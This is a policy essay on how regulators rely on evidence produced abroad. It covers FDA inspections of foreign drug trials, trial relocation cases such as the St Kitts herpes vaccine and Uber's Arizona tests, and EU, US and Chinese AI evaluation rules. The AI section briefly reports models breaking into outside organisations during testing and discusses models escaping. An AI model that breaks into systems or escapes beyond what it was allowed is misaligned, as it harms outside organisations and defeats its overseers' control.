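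Bollyky told Congress in July 2026 that 93 percent of the inspections between January 2016 and July 2023 took place in the United States. Of 2,732 inspections, 2,541 were in the United States and 20 were in China. He cited the study by McGuire and her colleagues, but their figures for 2017 to 2023 give a U.S. share of 70.8 percent.

The slightly different dates can't explain the gap, because Bollyky's numbers allow for at most 191 foreign inspections, while McGuire and her colleagues found 827 in a shorter period. GAO, using FDA records from fiscal year 2012 to March 2023, put the domestic share at 72 percent. The true share is therefore a little over 70 percent. Bollyky may have cited the wrong source for his numbers, since they end on 20 July 2023, the same day as another study he cites.

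The correct figure still shows that the FDA checks foreign sites much less. In a subset of recent applications for brand-name drugs, about two-thirds of the investigators in the major trials worked abroad. If that was typical, the FDA was roughly five times as likely to visit an American investigator as a foreign one. FDA officials told GAO that they are more interested in American sites because those sites show how a drug performs alongside usual American care, and that domestic visits are a more efficient use of inspectors' time. The first reason concerns whether results apply to American patients, and it doesn't justify checking the accuracy of foreign records less carefully.

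GAO counted 46 FDA inspections in China over more than 11 years, compared with 47 in Romania and 730 in India. India's figure is probably so high because many laboratories there test generic drugs. The Chinese figure includes any visits to sponsors, laboratories and ethics committees, so the FDA may have inspected fewer than 46 hospitals. It also leaves out most biological products, so it is a poor guide to how often the FDA has inspected gene-editing and cell-therapy trials like the three in which patients died.

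### A trial with 50 hospitals

Suppose the kidney tablet's main trial has 50 hospitals, and staff at five of them falsify data. If the FDA visits three of the hospitals, at the low end of its usual range, and chooses them at random, the chance that all three are honest is

45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 = 0.72,

so it has a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five dishonest ones. With ten visits the chance is 69 percent, and the FDA would need 22 to reach 95 percent. These figures assume that inspectors recognise false records whenever they see them. If they did so only half the time, three random visits would succeed about 14 percent of the time.

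The FDA uses a computer tool to rank investigators by 23 risk attributes, including deaths, severe side effects, complaints, enrolment and results. Reviewers then decide whom to inspect. Many sponsors now send their investigators' details in a standard electronic format, which has made the choice quicker.

How much the ranking helps depends on whether dishonest hospitals score highly. Suppose reviewers pick three hospitals at random from the 20 with the highest scores. If four of the five dishonest hospitals are among those 20, the chance of visiting at least one rises to 51 percent. If only one is, the chance falls to 15 percent, which is worse than ignoring the ranking. That could happen if careful forgers keep their numbers close to the average. The FDA could guard against this by always choosing one hospital at random from the full list, which would also show over time whether the ranking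 works.

Statistical checks on patients' data could help more, because they cover all 50 hospitals. A computer can compare each hospital with the other 49 and look for the warning signs that Carlisle found in his spreadsheets, or for a suspicious lack of side effects. Suppose the check flags three of the five dishonest hospitals and five of the 45 honest ones. If inspectors visited three of those eight at random, they would have an 82 percent chance of reaching at least one dishonest hospital.

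| How the FDA chooses hospitals | Visits | Chance of visiting at least one dishonest hospital |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 50 | 3 | 28% |
| At random from all 50 | 10 | 69% |
| At random from all 50 | 22 | 95% |
| From the 20 riskiest, if four are dishonest | 3 | 51% |
| From the 20 riskiest, if one is dishonest | 3 | 15% |
| From eight that a statistical check flagged, if three are dishonest | 3 | 82% |

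The last three rows rest on invented assumptions, and a real check might do worse. But they show that choosing hospitals well can help more than making seven extra visits. Statistical checks need every patient's data, though. They are therefore hardest to use on the trials regulators know least about, such as an early foreign trial that a company cites in an IND, for which it may send only a summary.

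An inspection that reaches one dishonest hospital can still miss up to four others. A regulator that finds false data at one site should treat it as a reason to inspect more. FDA reviewers can ask for further inspections, exclude a site's data, or rerun the analysis to see whether the result depends on that site's data. In a preliminary analysis, the FDA found that reviewers had recommended steps such as excluding data or requesting more information for 21 percent of the brand-name applications that led to inspections between fiscal years 2015 and 2019.

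### The military hospital in Beijing

None of this helps if the hospital won't let inspectors in. The House Select Committee on China, chaired by Moolenaar, publicised one such case on 23 November 2026 in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026). The hospital was the 5th Medical Center of the People's Liberation Army in Beijing, according to IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026). The committee alleges that an investigator there obstructed the FDA in 2021 and 2024 by requiring its inspectors to recognise Beijing's claims over Taiwan. Inspectors have no authority to make foreign policy, so the demand amounted to a refusal.

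The committee wants the FDA to refuse all data from Chinese military hospitals, so it has a stake in the allegation. But the allegation is more believable because the four FDA officials had described similar political demands in September, though without naming a hospital.

It is less clear who was responsible. IANS's account mentions one investigator, while the House Select Committee on China says in its summary that Chinese government representatives impeded inspections at military hospitals and in Xinjiang. Both may be right, since the army runs the hospital. The answer affects how suspicious the FDA should be of the hospital's data.

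### What a refusal should mean for the data

Suppose one hospital in ten falsifies data. If dishonest hospitals refuse inspections 10 percent of the time and honest ones 2 percent, then 36 percent of the hospitals that refuse are dishonest. But if the army orders all its hospitals to make the same demand about Taiwan, honest and dishonest ones will refuse equally often, and only one in ten of those that refuse will be dishonest, the same share as among all hospitals. A refusal that comes from government policy is therefore weak evidence that a particular hospital falsifies data.

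The FDA should still not count data in a drug's favour if its inspectors cannot enter the hospital that produced them. A hospital that knows no inspector can enter has less reason to keep honest records, and the sponsor could have chosen another hospital. The sponsor can also address access well before any dispute by writing a duty to admit inspectors into its contract with the hospital.

However, deleting the hospital's patients could reward a refusal, because the overall result would improve if the tablet did badly there. The FDA could prevent this by analysing the trial both with and without those patients and relying on the less favourable result. It should also keep any reports of deaths and injuries.

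Sometimes the FDA can't inspect even though the hospital is willing. In 2024 it rejected rivoceranib, a liver cancer drug, partly because travel restrictions had kept it from completing inspections of the clinical research, according to BioSpace's *Manufacturing issues prompt FDA to reject Hengrui-Elevar filings for third time*. China's long pandemic restrictions also delayed BeiGene's cancer drug Tevimbra, which the FDA approved 20 months after its target date, according to Pink Sheet's *Closed-Loop Inspections*. Travel restrictions aren't evidence against a hospital, and waiting made sense because inspectors could expect to get in eventually. The FDA has much less reason to wait for a hospital that has made the same political demand twice in three years.

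American law treats factories more severely than trial sites. If a factory obstructs an inspection, the FDA may classify its products as adulterated and ban their import, as *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer obstructs FDA Inspection* explains. Even so, Chinese factories have turned FDA inspectors away 150 times since 2021, with a peak of 62 in 2022, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. A similar penalty for trial sites might therefore give refusals more serious consequences without ending them.

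### Ways to check more

A 2023 spending law gave the FDA power to require trial sites to provide documents before an inspection or instead of one, but video tours remain voluntary. Foreign companies can still ignore a request for documents, as two Chinese makers of drug ingredients did before the FDA sent them warning letters, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*. Remote checks are probably most useful as preparation for a visit, because an inspector who has already read the protocol and examined the data can spend it talking to staff and looking at original records.

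The FDA can also read other regulators' inspection reports. It has agreements to exchange confidential information with regulators in Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. In 2022 it received 20 documents about 11 applications and sent 76 documents about 52 applications. FDA officials told GAO that documents from other regulators can inform a review but can't replace an FDA inspection, because each country inspects against different requirements. The documents could still help the agency decide where to inspect.

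Posting more inspectors abroad would cut the travel that drives some of them to quit. Goodwin notes that the FDA has had an office in Beijing since 2008 and recently added trial inspectors there. But the host government decides how many can come. China once held up visas for ten new drug inspectors the FDA already had the money to employ, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues*.

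Bollyky suggests charging companies a fee when they use foreign clinical data in an IND, and spending the money on inspecting research sites. He says a similar fee for foreign factories helped the FDA find breaches of manufacturing standards. His proposal is a good idea because a company that saves money by testing abroad would pay some of the cost of checking its work, and good foreign hospitals could still contribute data. The proposed discount for drugs first tested in the United States, worth about $2.3 million per application according to BioSpace, would also make foreign trials relatively more expensive, but it would raise no money for inspections.

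The fee has a timing problem, however. An American trial can begin 30 days after the company files an IND, but Ayalew and colleagues found that the FDA typically took 232 days to finish an inspection report after receiving a marketing application. Unless inspections became much faster, Americans would often take the drug before the FDA knew whether the foreign data were sound. The agency could inspect sooner if companies paid the fee and gave notice before starting the foreign trial, but they don't have to tell the FDA in advance about trials run outside an IND.

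An unannounced visit to a factory lets inspectors see the production line as it normally runs, because staff have no time to tidy up. The FDA made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. Surprise helps less at a hospital whose trial ended a year ago, because anyone who falsified records has had time to make them consistent, and the doctor who ran the trial may be away.

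Unannounced inspections are more useful while a trial is still running, when an inspector can ask to meet a patient whose visit a nurse recorded that morning. But an inspector who first has to apply for a visa can hardly arrive unannounced, so the FDA's staff in Beijing would have to do most of these inspections in China.

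## Do trials move to where oversight is weakest?

If a regulator gives foreign data the same weight as domestic data, a company can avoid its own country's rules by running its trial abroad. Doing so saves time and money, and rivals that stay at home fall behind. Governments that want the business then have a reason to keep their rules light, and the stricter country's rules protect fewer people.

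A stricter rule can do more harm than good if it drives trials abroad. Suppose 10,000 people a year join early trials at home, and one in 1,000 is seriously injured, or ten people in all, compared with two in 1,000 abroad. A new rule then cuts the risk at home by a fifth. If every trial stays, there will be eight injuries. But if the rule drives a quarter of the trials abroad, there will be six injuries at home and five abroad, or eleven in all. With these numbers, the rule does net harm once more than one trial in six leaves. A regulator that counted only injuries at home would see them fall from ten to six and think the rule had worked.

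How much this matters depends on how readily sponsors move.

### Who runs the trials in China

China is the obvious place to look for relocated trials, which sponsors place abroad at least partly because the rules there are lighter. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *From Free Rider to Innovator*, Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026) found that China had less than 8 percent of the world's clinical trials in 2010 and had overtaken the United States by 2020. HHS counts more than 7,100 trials registered in China in 2024, or 39 percent of the world's. Verst (2026), testifying to Congress for the research firm IQVIA, put China's share of phase 1 trials in 2025 at 31 percent and America's at 27 percent.

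Those figures count trials by where they take place, while others count them by where the sponsor has its headquarters. By headquarters, Chinese companies started 1 percent of the world's trials in 2009 and 32 percent in 2025, compared with 35 percent for American companies, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). Bollyky told Congress that China's share of trial starts had risen from 1 percent to roughly 30 percent. His figures match the count of trials by Chinese companies, though they sound like a count of trials in China. A count by headquarters can't show whether trials are relocating, because Chinese companies' share stays the same when an American company moves a trial to Shanghai.

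Most of the growth in China's trials isn't relocation. Chinese companies account for 88 percent of the increase in private-sector trials since 2015, while foreign multinationals' activity stayed fairly flat, according to VoxDev's *How China became a global pharmaceutical powerhouse* (2026), an article by the same three economists. Foreign companies can account for at most the other 12 percent, and some of them were testing drugs to sell in China. American companies started only 11 percent of the trials in China in 2025.

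The 88 percent figure covers only the private sector, so we can learn little from it about trials that hospitals started themselves, where Chinese oversight was weakest. It also misses licensed drugs. An American company that licenses a drug after its first trial in Shanghai benefits from Chinese rules without moving a trial. HHS puts global companies' spending on licences for Chinese drugs and other assets at more than $137 billion in 2025. Early research shifts to China if investors buy Chinese drugs instead of paying for first trials in Boston.

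### What made the trials grow

Barwick and colleagues think the main cause was health insurance. Until 2016, China's public insurance mostly covered cheap generics. The government then began covering new drugs in return for price cuts that averaged about 50 percent. Companies sold so much more that revenue from the covered cancer drugs rose by 500 percent. Trials grew most for the diseases where coverage expanded most, and did not rise sharply for diseases where it didn't expand.

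Companies started 1,004 more cancer trials in China in 2024 than in 2016. *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, attributes 43 percent of that increase to the insurance reform and 24 percent to growing scientific knowledge and researchers returning from America. Faster review of trial applications, China's adoption of international standards and industrial subsidies together explain less than 1 percent. Low costs and hospitals with many untreated patients could explain some of the remaining third or so.

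Bollyky attributes much more of the growth in trials to state support than the economists do. Their evidence against him is that trials grew just as fast in cities outside the government's main subsidy programme. But cheap loans or tax breaks available nationwide would have helped companies in both groups of cities, so the comparison can't rule them out as a cause of the growth.

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, tried to isolate the effect of faster review. Companies waited about 500 days for permission to start a trial before China's 2015 reform, and fewer than 100 by 2021. The wait fell by different amounts for different kinds of drug, mainly because some had longer backlogs. The researchers compared 109 categories and found that where the wait fell by an extra 227 days, companies filed about 67 to 97 percent more applications in 2018–2021. (The paper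 reports 51 to 68 percent, but those figures are logarithms that haven't been converted to percentages.) The pattern didn't exist before the reform, and the categories with the biggest cuts in waiting time weren't those that gained most from the insurance reform.

This is hard to reconcile with an effect of less than 1 percent. Barwick and colleagues do estimate that the 2015 reform raised the number of trials by about 8 percent, and they measure the boom in cancer trials from 2016, when review had already begun to speed up. But the two teams still disagree about how much the faster reviews mattered.

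The reform didn't weaken oversight. The Chinese regulator grew from about 70 reviewers to about 800 by 2018 and raised the penalties for falsified data. Applications increased while the regulator became both faster and stricter, which suggests that companies mind delays more than scrutiny. A better test of whether trials move to weaker oversight would be a country that dropped a safety check and changed nothing else, but there seems to be no study of one.

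Australia is closer to a test of whether trials move to lighter oversight, because foreign companies do go there for their first trials. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that the number of phase 1 cancer trials started there each year rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and that small North American companies sponsored most of them. But Australia's lighter notification scheme dates from 1991, so it can't by itself explain a rise that came two decades later. In 2011 the government began refunding more than 40 percent of small companies' research spending, which fits the timing better.

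According to Verst, American companies still run most of their phase 1 trials at home, and those that start abroad choose Australia more often than China. They complain mainly about the time and money it takes to assemble an investigational new drug application (IND), and many keep working on one while the foreign trial runs. Australia requires ethics review and its regulator inspects trials, so these companies seem to want a quick start under rules the FDA will respect, rather than the weakest oversight available.

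### The herpes vaccine on St Kitts

A few people do look for a place where nobody will check their trials. William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had made a vaccine from a live, weakened herpes virus. He also had cancer, and thought going through the FDA would take years he didn't have. After failing to get federal funding or an ethics committee, he took the trial to the Caribbean island of St Kitts, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. Rational Vaccines, which he had founded with the film-maker Agustín Fernández, sponsored the trial.

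Between April and August 2016, Halford injected 20 people who had herpes, most of them Americans who had flown in for the trial. He planned to give each person three injections, and he gave them in a house. He admitted in the consent form that he was flouting FDA rules. The company offered to cover some participants' travel costs and pay them $500 for completing the trial.

KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched 'Rogue' Trial* describes what happened to several participants. One man had ringing in his ears and slurred speech after the first dose and said a year later that he still had them. Halford blamed a cold. A woman had numbness and then a 30-day outbreak of herpes after her second dose. Halford suggested a mosquito-borne virus and later removed her from the trial. He had promised to follow everyone for a year, but stopped sending questionnaires to two people who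 said he had dropped them. Other participants thought the vaccine had helped. With so few people and no independent follow-up, nobody can tell whether the vaccine caused the symptoms or the improvements.

The data were nearly worthless as evidence. Losing track of people who report problems makes a vaccine look safer than it is. Halford also gave at least one participant booster shots in Illinois while he was collecting results. A journal rejected his paper, which one reviewer called "partly a vision, partly science, and partly wishful thinking". The FDA couldn't have counted the trial in the vaccine's favour, because its rule on foreign data requires ethics review.

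The trial was still useful to the company. Investors, including Peter Thiel, put $7 million into the research after hearing about its supposed success. Fernández planned to send the data to the FDA anyway, and hoped offshore trials would put political pressure on the agency.

Halford died in June 2017, before the trial became widely known. The government of St Kitts said nobody had told it about the trial and opened an investigation, Scientific American reported. In 2018 the FDA began a criminal investigation, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research*. The article also reports that Halford had injected people in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013. Three people he injected, two of them on St Kitts, sued the company, according to KFF Health News' *Participants In Rogue Herpes Vaccine Research Take Legal Action*.

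### Uber's cars in Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel of each. California required a $150 permit for such tests, and 20 companies already had one. Uber argued that it didn't need one because its cars couldn't yet drive without a person watching them. A week later the state revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed them.

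Arizona required no special permit to test self-driving cars and, unlike California, didn't make companies report how often a person had to take over from the software. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 but kept testing in Arizona. Later that year it cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The employee in the car was watching a video on her phone. The board mainly blamed her inattention, but it also faulted Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient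 oversight. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

The timing leaves little doubt about why the cars left California, but staying might not have saved Herzberg. California didn't test the software either, and it gave Uber a permit within three months. Its reporting rule might have helped by showing officials how immature the system was. Shortly after the crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, a competitor, had reported about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that can't explain such a large gap.

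Unlike Halford's results, Uber's data were good. The car had recorded what its sensors detected and how the software responded, so investigators could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second. Weak oversight exposed the public to a dangerous test but did not make the records less accurate.

### Recognising a relocated trial

A regulator that wanted to treat relocated trials differently would first have to identify them, but motives are hard to prove and often mixed. The kidney tablet's owner might choose Shanghai because a hospital there has hundreds of suitable patients, and also welcome the lighter rules.

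A regulator can more easily establish whether any authority or ethics committee had already refused or stopped the trial. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell ethics committees about earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little sign that sponsors were shopping for lenient committees. A regulator can also check where the participants live. A company might test a drug on St Kitts because many islanders have the disease, but if it flies in Americans to take part, it probably chose the island for another reason, such as weaker oversight.

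Neither question would reveal that a company went to Melbourne to avoid preparing a full IND. That trial is also relocated, but it still has a competent ethics committee and a regulator that can stop it. The company's motive matters less than which check it avoided and what it did instead. If it skipped the FDA's review of its animal data, it could have paid independent toxicologists to review the data and could show the FDA their report. Halford ran his trial without an ethics committee and had no substitute for one.

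The FDA has said it will now review foreign studies more rigorously if the sponsor ran them without an IND or the equivalent filing for devices, according to Martinez-Clark in *Will Your Medical Device's Latin American FIH Study Pass New FDA Scrutiny?* This approach doesn't depend on why a sponsor went abroad, so it will burden many companies that had good reasons to, but a careful company should be able to answer the extra questions.

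### Refusing the data

Regulators could refuse data from trials that sponsors moved to escape review. This makes sense when another authority has stopped a trial for safety reasons and the sponsor runs it elsewhere without fixing the problem.

But the threat of refusal would have done little to deter Halford or Uber. Halford's trial attracted investors even though the FDA couldn't use it, and Uber wanted its test miles mainly to improve its own software.

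### Charging more for foreign trials

In November 2025 the FDA tried to bring trials back to the United States by proposing higher fees for companies that ran no phase 1 trial there, with annual payments starting once they filed an investigational new drug (IND) application. BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad* reported that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, called this part of an "America-first agenda".

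According to FDA minutes in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026), drug companies objected that a threefold difference in fees would be "excessively punitive". They also argued that fees might not affect the main reasons for going abroad and could drive more development out of the country. In March 2026 the FDA dropped the penalty and agreed to a discount instead. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) described the change as swapping a $10 million penalty for a $2 million reduction.

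To get the discount, which would halve the application fee, a company would need at least one phase 1 trial "anchored" in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress would have to approve the change. The FDA and industry struggled to define "anchored", and the FDA worried about how to verify that a company qualified. Companies also asked about rare diseases with few American patients and about trials that start in several countries at once.

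The discount will probably change few decisions. BioSpace's *For PDUFA VIII, the Most Valuable Incentive May Be Time* points out that companies would get it years after choosing where to run their first trial. Most would never get it, because only about 11 percent of drugs in phase 1 reach an application. By the Reagan-Udall Foundation's figures, 63 percent reach phase 2, 31 percent of those reach phase 3, and 58 percent of those reach an application. A discount of $2.3 million is therefore worth an average of about $260,000 to a company planning phase 1, and it arrives about nine years later. The original penalty would have had more effect because companies would have started paying much earlier, but small companies would have had to pay it when they had the least money.

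Neither version targets weak oversight. A company would lose the discount whether it ran all its phase 1 trials in Denmark or in a country where nobody inspects them. A fee that paid for inspections, as Bollyky suggests, would at least improve checks on foreign trials.

### Applying home rules abroad

A government could also make its own companies and researchers follow its rules wherever they work. The FDA told KFF Health News that it has no jurisdiction over offshore trials that don't seek its approval, although it can act if someone exports an unapproved vaccine for research or injects it in the United States. Many American universities promise HHS that an ethics committee will review all their research on people, including research abroad. Halford's university had made that promise but told HHS that the trial was an "outside activity" for his company.

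Requiring an IND for every American company's foreign trial would go too far. It would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, and a small company could avoid the rule by licensing its drug to a foreign partner. A narrower law could require American companies and researchers to get approval from an independent ethics committee and register the trial publicly before injecting anyone in any country. Serious companies already do both, so the law would add almost no burden for them. It would also have let prosecutors act against Halford for the St Kitts injections themselves.

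### Easing the rules at home

If companies leave mainly because of delay, the most direct answer is to remove delays that protect nobody. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, blames manufacturing requirements in particular for the delay. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's report, based on a meeting that the biotechnology industry paid for, proposes lighter requirements for familiar kinds of drug and fuller review for new ones. Participants warned that an elaborate system for ranking risks could be more rigid than the current one. They also noted that Australia's regulator can leave so much to ethics committees because those committees have the staff to judge the science. American committees would need the same expertise before the FDA could safely leave as much to them.

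Easing the rules would help ordinary companies that now run trials in Melbourne to save time. It wouldn't have kept Halford in the United States unless the country had stopped requiring ethics review. Uber left California over a $150 permit that it could have got by applying, so the state had little to ease.

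## How regulators now rely on AI evaluations run elsewhere

Uber had to move its cars to Arizona to test them under lighter rules, but an AI developer can test a model at home and still offer it abroad. Most leading models come from the United States and China, so other governments must either rely on tests run there or run their own.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that are among the most capable and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

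*Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the text of the main rule. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the model secure. Article 55 doesn't restrict where the tests take place or require any government to supervise them, so a developer can test a model in California and use the results to comply in the EU.

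The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details what a developer can do to show that it complies, although following the code isn't conclusive proof. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. The others must use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that they comply.

A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it sends a shorter version first. The report must contain all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. It must also explain what the developer did to draw out the model's full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The code sets no pass mark, so the developer decides in advance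 how much risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision.

The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is too few to reveal much. If the developer had scored one answer in ten wrongly, there would be a 59 percent chance that five samples included none of the errors, compared with less than 1 percent for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should do so routinely.

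Foreign law can still limit what the AI Office sees. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it, including the law of its home country. If the US government classified the results of an AI evaluation on biological weapons, an American developer might have to withhold them from the AI Office.

### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

The code also requires independent outsiders to test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. It applies only if the developer foresees no materially different danger and the new model scores no more than trivially higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks. This exception should rarely cover a developer's most capable new model.

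The second exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough, and explain in its Model Report why it used no outside evaluator. This exception is easier to abuse than the first, because a developer that offers poor terms might attract no qualified applicants.

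An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the developer financially or operationally and the developer doesn't control it. It also needs relevant expertise and good information security. The developer should give the evaluator adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It should also allow enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days.

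The code's definition of independence doesn't mention the evaluator's country. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or a private American laboratory would therefore seem to count, without the EU assessing British or American oversight. The EU is judging each test on its merits, much as the FDA does with foreign drug trials. It is still developing requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications, and the European Commission invited experts to a workshop to help.

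### Tests by the AI Office itself

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on these results. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows this if the information the Office has requested from the developer isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

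The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to request a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. The Commission can also request every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act.

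The regulation also requires the Commission, before appointing an expert, to consider any contracts the expert has had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A laboratory that a developer recently hired might therefore be acceptable under the code but a poor choice for the Commission's own evaluation.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor.

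### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.)

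The AI Office sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and another, about safety and security, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked these developers what access they had given outside evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. These are good questions because an outside test does little for safety if the testers saw only a restricted version of the model or the developer ignored their advice.

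In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after their models broke into outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Insufficient information is also a ground for an Article 92 evaluation, but the Commission doesn't seem to have announced one yet.

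Those break-ins exposed a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the EU market, not models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that, according to a Commission official, the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office can judge the results of a test in California, but it has little say in whether the test is run safely before such an escape.

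The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself rather than rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has a 60-member scientific panel and a new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. But the AI Office began enforcement with a team of only 36 people, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For now, the AI Office will probably have to accept most results without repeating the tests.

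### California, New York and Washington

American state law relies on developers to publish their own accounts of risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

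SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. The penalty still helps foreign regulators, because a developer that misdescribes its tests in California now risks punishment at home.

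New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office to oversee these developers.

Neither state approves models before release, so neither has to decide whether a foreign test is good enough. A developer could meet its duties with tests run in London or Beijing if it described them truthfully.

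The US government may examine models before release, but on terms it hasn't disclosed. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A European official therefore can't tell from public documents what the Americans test for, what result would worry them, or whether they would accept a foreign institute's tests. Unless the US government shares its findings privately, the fact that it has examined a model is little evidence that the model is safe.

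### What China tests before registration

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it is offered to the public. The company may assess the service itself or hire someone else to do it. Officials also test the model with their own questions.

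A national technical standard sets out the company's test in unusual detail. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

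This is the clearest pass mark in any of these systems, but it applies mostly to a model's answers. A model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. A European regulator can therefore learn little from the test about the dangers the EU's code emphasises, such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The measures and the standard give no credit for a foreign regulator's evaluation. The 2024 version of the standard also required a company that built its service on someone else's model to choose one already registered in China. An American model could not meet that condition with test results from California, however good. Of these regulators, China's are the least willing to rely on tests from abroad, but they are checking for different things.

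### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find software security flaws better than most humans. Anthropic judged the model too risky for general release and gave access to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 other unnamed organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that AISI published its own assessment within about a week. The institute found Mythos significantly more capable than earlier models but couldn't say whether it could break into well-defended systems.

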